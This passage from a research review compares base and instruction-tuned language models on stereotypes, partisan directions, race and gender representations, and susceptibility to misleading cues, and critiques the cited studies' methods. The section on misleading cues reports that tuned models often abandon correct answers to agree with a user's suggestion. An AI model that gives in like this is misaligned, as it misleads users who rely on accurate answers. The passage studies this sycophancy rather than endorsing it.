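In the second row, the interaction doubles only because the model is more confident. In the third row, the joint drop is the same, but the components no longer back each other up. A positive interaction can also come from counterweights, which Ahmad and colleagues found in base models too, so both versions must be tested to distinguish counterweights from backups.

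A small group of heads can be compared fairly with a random set, but a large group may leave too few other heads to build a matching set. In Pythia 2.8B, Wang removed a group of 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which destroyed 97.1% of its advantage on repeated text. The group contained more than half the heads in 17 layers, so no random set of other heads could match it layer by layer. Removing a layer-matched set that shared 222 heads with the group destroyed 90.5% of the advantage, while removing a set of other heads, matched only in size, destroyed 2.9%.

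The number of directions that must be erased is a different measure. Many copies can share one direction, so a concept can be highly redundant even when the count is one. A higher count after tuning would suggest that the concept had spread to more directions. For a concept with two classes, LEACE always erases one dimension at each layer, so its count cannot differ between versions. Iterative nullspace projection can give different counts, but they depend on the amount of data and the stopping rule, which must be the same for both versions. It would be best to record both the number of directions needed to bring a new probe down to chance and the number needed to remove, say, 90% of the preference. Erasing equal numbers of random directions would show how much of the effect comes from general damage.

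A search found no published study that measures redundancy in this way for stereotypes in both a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The closest is work by Yahia and colleagues on OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They used causal tracing, restoring activations at one position, either in a single layer or in a window of neighbouring attention or MLP layers. The tracing profiles of the two versions never differed by more than 0.17, on a scale where 1 is full recovery of the stereotyped preference. Restoring activations from the other version worked almost as well as restoring the model's own, with a difference of at most 0.024 for the group word after the first layer. That is a weak test of a shared mechanism, because the activations still consist largely of the word's embedding that early in the network.

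Restoring one state also shows only whether that state is enough to bring the preference back. The result could be the same whether that state is the only sufficient copy or one of ten, so the base and tuned models could have similar profiles but very different amounts of redundancy.

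## What instruction tuning changes in stereotypes and other social concepts

Studies that compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions report different effects of tuning on social concepts. Some find that the tuned model still represents the concept, but that the concept affects the output less. Others find that the tuned model represents the concept less often, or that tuning creates a bias the base model barely had. These findings could all be correct, since the studies cover different concepts.

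The most direct evidence suggests that stereotypes persist through instruction tuning. Besides the similar tracing profiles, Yahia and colleagues found that tuning changed the preference for stereotypes by different amounts for different types of bias, but the preference was strongest for gender, followed by profession and race, both before and after tuning. Research on partisan politics examines the model's internals more closely.

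### Partisan politics in Llama 3.1 8B

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B along a partisan direction. The direction came from a probe Tam had previously trained on the Instruct version's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18, the probe scored a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time. A text's partisan score is the dot product of its activation with this direction, and positive scores are Republican.

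Tam then ran 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday topics through both versions, from "Abortion access in America should be" to "The best way to cook a steak is". Tam also trained a sparse autoencoder on the tweets, with 32,768 features, 64 of them active at a time. Tam read the tweets that activated the most partisan features and identified five features that track political content, such as attacks on Biden or support for progressive laws.

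| Measurement on the 84 prompts | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Range of partisan scores | −0.50 to 1.25 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different features active on at least one prompt | 706 | 244 |
| The five political features | Active on some prompts | Never active |

The outputs differed in the same way. The base model continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own voice, while the Instruct version called it a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

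Tam steered the base and Instruct versions by adding the same feature directions at layer 18. With the anti-Biden direction at a strength of 6, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct version still described what the programmes are for. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves partisan structure intact but stops it from affecting the output.

The steering results are good evidence that the Instruct version is less sensitive to these features, but "severs" is too strong. In the earlier work, Tam reversed the stance of the same Instruct model by pushing along the full partisan direction. At a strength of 6, the full direction moves the partisan score by 12, while the anti-Biden feature moves it by 1.46. A larger push along the feature might also have changed the Instruct version's answers. Tam notes that steering moved the partisan score equally in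 both versions, but adding a fixed vector changes a dot product by the same amount in any model.

The narrower range of scores is also hard to interpret, because Tam fitted the direction only on the Instruct version and acknowledges that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship. Some of those scores are far outside the usual range for tweets, where the two parties averaged −0.086 and 0.080.

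The chat template may also explain part of the difference. Tam does not say whether the Instruct version received one or at which token the activations were read. The Instruct version's answers often restate the prompt instead of continuing it, which suggests it did receive a template. If the activations were read at the template's last token, that token was the same for all 84 prompts, while the base model's last token varied. This alone could narrow the scores and reduce the number of active features.

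A political feature can still be present when its value is exactly zero. This type of autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a feature that falls from 60th to 65th place has the same value as one that is absent.

The direction also captures more than politics. The Instruct version's answers were balanced, but its scores averaged 0.169, on the Republican side. Tam traced 68% of this average to a constant in the autoencoder that reflects the typical congressional tweet. Most of the features' contribution came from a single feature that responds to numbered points and formal citations, which were more common in Republican tweets. Erasing the partisan direction could therefore change the format of the model's answers as well as their political slant.

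### Race and colour in Llama 3

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that tuning can strengthen one expression of a stereotype while weakening another. They tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement linking "black" or "white" to words such as "grenade" or "guilty". Implicit prompts listed a negative and a positive word and asked the model to assign "black" to one and "white" to the other.

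| Prompt type | Stereotyped answers, base | Stereotyped answers, tuned | Unbiased value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The words "black" and "white" can refer to race or to colour. When the implicit prompts included an instruction to treat the words purely as colours, the tuned model's rate hardly changed, at 93.6%. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the rate fell to 38.5%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the tuned model reads the ambiguous words as colours, so the training that discourages racial stereotypes has no effect.

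This also makes it less clear that the 91.4% measures racial bias. A model could pair "black" with "guilty" because English often uses dark colours for bad things. Sun and colleagues count such an answer as biased because a reader could plausibly take it as racial.

To test their explanation, they used activation patching to find out what "black" and "white" stand for inside the smaller Llama 3 8B:

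1. Ask the model whether the placeholder word "something" refers to race or color, and record the probability of each answer.
2. Run an association prompt and store the activation at "black" or "white" from one layer.
3. Ask the first question again, but replace the placeholder's activation at layer 2 with the stored one.
4. Repeat this for every source layer and average the changes in probability.

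The race-blind score is the average change in the probability of "color" minus the average change in the probability of "race". If "color" gains 0.25 and "race" gains 0.06, the score is 0.19. The table gives the scores for implicit prompts.

| Words in the association prompt | Tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", ambiguous | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
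| Names associated with Black or white people | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the tuned version, the ambiguous words score almost the same as colours and very differently from names. Sun and colleagues report that, in ambiguous contexts, base models are equally likely to interpret a word as referring to race or colour, while tuned models are 52.2% less likely to interpret it as referring to race.

The evidence about the base model is much weaker, because its scores hardly differ even when the meaning is clear. The scores for names and colours differ by 0.534 in the tuned version but by only 0.016 in the base model. The base model may represent race and colour equally in all these cases, but more likely the question does not work well on a model without instruction training. Adding worked examples to the question could show which explanation is right.

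A second method asks the model to describe an inserted activation in its own words instead of forcing a choice. Race-related descriptions were 74% less common in the tuned model than in the base model for implicit prompts, and 60% less common for explicit prompts. Yet tuning increased bias on the implicit prompts and reduced it on the explicit ones. The drop in racial content therefore cannot explain both changes in bias unless the two tasks also differ in some other way.

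### Restoring awareness of race

If the tuned model gives stereotyped answers because it represents "black" and "white" as colours, making it represent them as race should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues tested this in two ways on the 8B Instruct version, which had an implicit bias of 97.3% beforehand.

They first replaced the activations at "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", which lowered implicit bias to 71.2%. Replacing them in early layers worked best, and replacing them only after layer 18 had little or no effect. A useful control would be to do the same with activations from "Color: black and white", because any replacement also removes information about the rest of the prompt that the original activations contained.

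The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that paired an ambiguous sentence with a response about race. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights. Training only the first 20 layers lowered implicit bias to 42.3%, and training only the last 12 lowered it to 58.7%. The early-layer version also gave fewer stereotyped answers to explicit prompts (11.5%, down from 61.1%). It failed to give a clear answer to only 3.7% of questions, so evasion explains little of the improvement.

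The fine-tuning is a less specific test than replacing activations. Many of the training responses were about discrimination, so the model may have learned to recognise unfair treatment as well as to read "black" and "white" as race.

The 61.1% also shows that the study's two halves examined models with different patterns of bias. The 70B model had low explicit bias and high implicit bias, while the 8B model had high bias of both kinds before the intervention. Sun and colleagues therefore used patching and restoration experiments on the 8B model to explain a contrast they had observed in the 70B model. They have good evidence that adding racial meaning can reduce bias, but it is less certain that tuning caused the bias by removing that meaning.

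### Misleading cues

The clearest case of tuning creating a bias is in answers to multiple-choice questions. Gupta and colleagues used seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, irrelevant facts or arguments, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier turn in which the model had chosen a wrong option. They counted a model as misled if it answered correctly without the cue but switched to the wrong answer that the cue favoured.

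Raw counts of how often each version gave in exaggerate the difference, because the base models produced fewer usable cases. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, kept the right answer 3,162 times and the tuned version 6,733 times. Base models also rarely gave a recognisable answer letter when the prompt contained a misleading argument. A fairer comparison divides the number of times a model gave in by the number of times it either gave in or kept the right answer.

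| Model family | Gave in, base | Gave in, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 49.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.4% | 23.6% |

The rate rises substantially in four model families but falls by more than half in Qwen, so the effect of tuning depends on the base model.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the OLMo 2 checkpoints between the base and final versions. Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on preferences between answers. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of giving in from 5.3% to 57.7% of the questions the model could answer without a cue. The direction that separates giving in from resisting was also nearly complete at that point. It had a cosine of 0.83 with the final direction and predicted the model's behaviour about as well (0.755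 against 0.759, where chance is 0.5).

The directions in the tuned models affect the output. Subtracting them corrected 7 to 20% of the errors that cues had caused, while subtracting a random direction corrected less than 5%. Gupta and colleagues chose the strength of the subtraction so that at least 90% of correct answers stayed correct. The share of corrected errors may be small because these directions carry only part of the cues' effect, or because subtracting them more strongly would damage correct answers.

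As described earlier, the signal measured three to five times stronger after tuning, but the two versions had different baselines. Chen and colleagues traced one cue, the user's stated answer, more precisely in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They found that information about it reaches the last token around layer 12, before the model retrieves an answer from layer 17 onwards. Replacing the outputs of four early attention heads with their outputs from a prompt without the user's answer reduced agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5%. Many of the same heads already respond to a stated answer in the base model, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

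Different kinds of user pressure involve partly different heads. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. The opinion signal was also spread over more heads in Mistral and Gemma than in Llama. Editing a few heads could therefore work well for one cue in one model and poorly for other cues or models.

### Gender defaults before and after tuning

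Some biases that seem to come from tuning already exist in the base model. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four instruction-tuned models pictures of workers whose gender was impossible to tell. Most of the models avoided mentioning gender when asked open-ended questions. When they had to guess, the models usually answered "male", even for occupations in which most workers are women. Each model called between 88 and 97% of the hairdressers male.

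The researchers measured gender associations inside the models by projecting the activation at each image patch into the model's text embedding space and finding the 20 nearest words in a balanced list of male and female words. For occupations such as florist and hairdresser, the nearest words leaned female in the middle layers but shifted back towards male near the final layer. For firefighters and construction workers, they leaned male throughout.

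The base version of Qwen2-VL-7B showed a milder form of the same late decline in female associations. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the pattern and instruction tuning amplifies it. They compared only one pair of models, using 25 images per occupation, and measured internal associations rather than answers.

The late decline may also have little effect on the male answers. The model predicts its answer from the last text position, so changes at the image patches affect the answer only if later attention heads carry them there. By the time the female association fades, the answer may already depend on information copied from earlier layers.

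An intervention at layer 16, near the middle of the tuned Qwen2-VL, shows that the earlier association affects the model's guesses. Projecting a gender direction out of the image patches reduced the share of nurses the model called female from 65% to 30%, and the share of preschool teachers from 60% to 40%. This pushed the guesses further towards the male default instead of making them more even, so the model must have stored that default elsewhere or expressed it along other directions.

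The direction of a gender default can also depend on the task. Gadhia (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked successive versions of OLMo 3 to write stories about people with given occupations and levels of education. When the prompt did not state a gender, every tuning stage raised the odds that the model would make the person female. Compared with the US workforce, the models favoured women except in heavily male-dominated occupations. We can therefore infer little about a text model's default in stories from a male default in one-word guesses about images.

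### Stereotypes that vary with the task

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared seven tuned models on seven tasks covering nine types of bias, including caste, accent and religion. Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts on which the model chose the stereotyped option, so 0.5 means no overall preference. The table gives three examples.

| Task | Models | Refusal rate | Stereotype score |
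|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between groups for a role or resource | Average of seven | 16.1% | 0.980 |
| Completing a sentence about a group | Average of seven | 9.7% | 0.815 |
| Judging which of two statements is more plausible | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not given here | 0.156 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. Claude Haiku's score on the plausibility task fits this conclusion, but the decision results do not. The decision task is explicit, yet the models chose the stereotyped option almost every time they answered. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 on decisions and only 0.574 on sentence completion, which is the opposite of the claimed pattern.

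Refusals do not reverse this result. If we count every refusal as an unstereotyped answer and ignore other unusable responses, GPT-5.4-mini gave a stereotyped answer to about 77% of the decision prompts, compared with 56% of the sentence completions. The data clearly show that bias depends on the task, but they do not show that it always rises as the task becomes less explicit.

The models also refused negative associations more often than positive ones. In fill-in-the-blank prompts about race, they refused 13.6% of the negative descriptions and 3.4% of the positive ones. For caste, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. These models would therefore look more cautious on a benchmark of mostly negative stereotypes than on one that also included positive stereotypes about privileged groups.

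Kumar and colleagues attribute these patterns to safety training, but they tested no base models, so the differences between tasks could have existed before tuning. A comparison with less cautious tuned models, such as Grok 4.1, cannot separate the effect of safety training from differences in pretraining data or model size.

### What could reconcile the findings

The results on partisanship and race are more alike than their interpretations suggest. In both cases, the tuned model showed less of a concept where the researchers looked for it, but could still represent it. A probe could separate the two parties' tweets using activations from Tam's Instruct version, and Sun and colleagues' tuned model represented race when given names. Tuning may therefore change which inputs activate a concept without deleting it. It could also weaken an active concept's effect on the answer.

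Misleading cues probably behave differently because of the kind of concept involved. Text on the internet contains many stereotypes and partisan arguments, so a base model can learn them by predicting the next word. Accepting a user's suggestion is more a conversational behavior, which fine-tuning on helpful answers trains directly. We would therefore expect tuning to change how models express stereotypes, but to create much of their tendency to give in to users. The exception is a base model whose pretraining data included text from tuned models, as may be the case for Qwen.

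Differences between models add to the disagreement. The tuned 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 had very different levels of explicit bias. *Whose Norms?* (2026) studied conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences, and found that tuning made Llama more likely to accept the preference but made Mistral and DeepSeek more likely to follow the norm. Developers use different data and training methods, so instruction tuning may have no single effect on social concepts.

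The results also depend on the prompts and measures used. A chat template could account for some of the narrowing that Tam found, and race could seem equally present everywhere if the base model does not follow the question. Studying a single concept in several model pairs, with and without the template, would test these explanations. Each test would measure whether the concept is present, whether adding or removing it changes the answer, and how the answer varies across tasks.

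### Applying an edit to the other version

If tuning leaves a concept in place and changes only how the model uses it, a direction that represents the concept in the base model should also represent it in the tuned model. But removing that direction might appear to do nothing, because the tuned model's answers were already neutral. Researchers would need to test the edit on prompts where the bias still appears, such as those that test for it implicitly. An edit to the components that turn the concept into an answer is less likely to carry over from the base model to the tuned one, because tuning would have changed them.

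Removing a concept that the tuned model already represents too weakly could make the bias worse. Sun and colleagues lowered bias in the tuned model by adding racial meaning, even though erasing race might seem to reduce stereotypes in the base model. Similarly, in the vision-language experiment, removing gender information made the model default to "male" more often. Adding racial meaning to a base model may not help, however, because it has not been trained to avoid stereotypes once it recognises race.

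When instruction tuning creates a bias, the tuned model is a better place than the base model to look for an edit that reduces it. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed misleading cues too rarely for researchers to fit a reliable direction. For the same reason, removing the tuned model's direction from the base model would correct little bias.

The low cosines between base and tuned directions for these cues suggest, but do not prove, that edits will transfer poorly. Within the tuned Llama, directions for different cues had an average cosine of only about 0.07, yet subtracting one cue's direction corrected 21.9% of the errors caused by another. The matching direction corrected 29.2%, and a random one corrected 0.8%. Directions with low cosines can therefore have overlapping effects on the answer, so researchers have to test a base model's direction in the tuned version to learn whether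 it works there.

Redundancy makes it harder to transfer single-component edits from a base model to its tuned version. Suppose a base model relies mainly on one of two heads that carry the same stereotype, and tuning strengthens the other. Removing the first head would then reduce the stereotype in the base model but not in the tuned one, even though the head's function has not changed. Laya showed a similar pattern, in which training strengthened the model's use of descriptions but left its use of names available as a fallback. When an edit fails to transfer, conditional co-ablation starting from the original component could show whether the tuned model has a spare copy.
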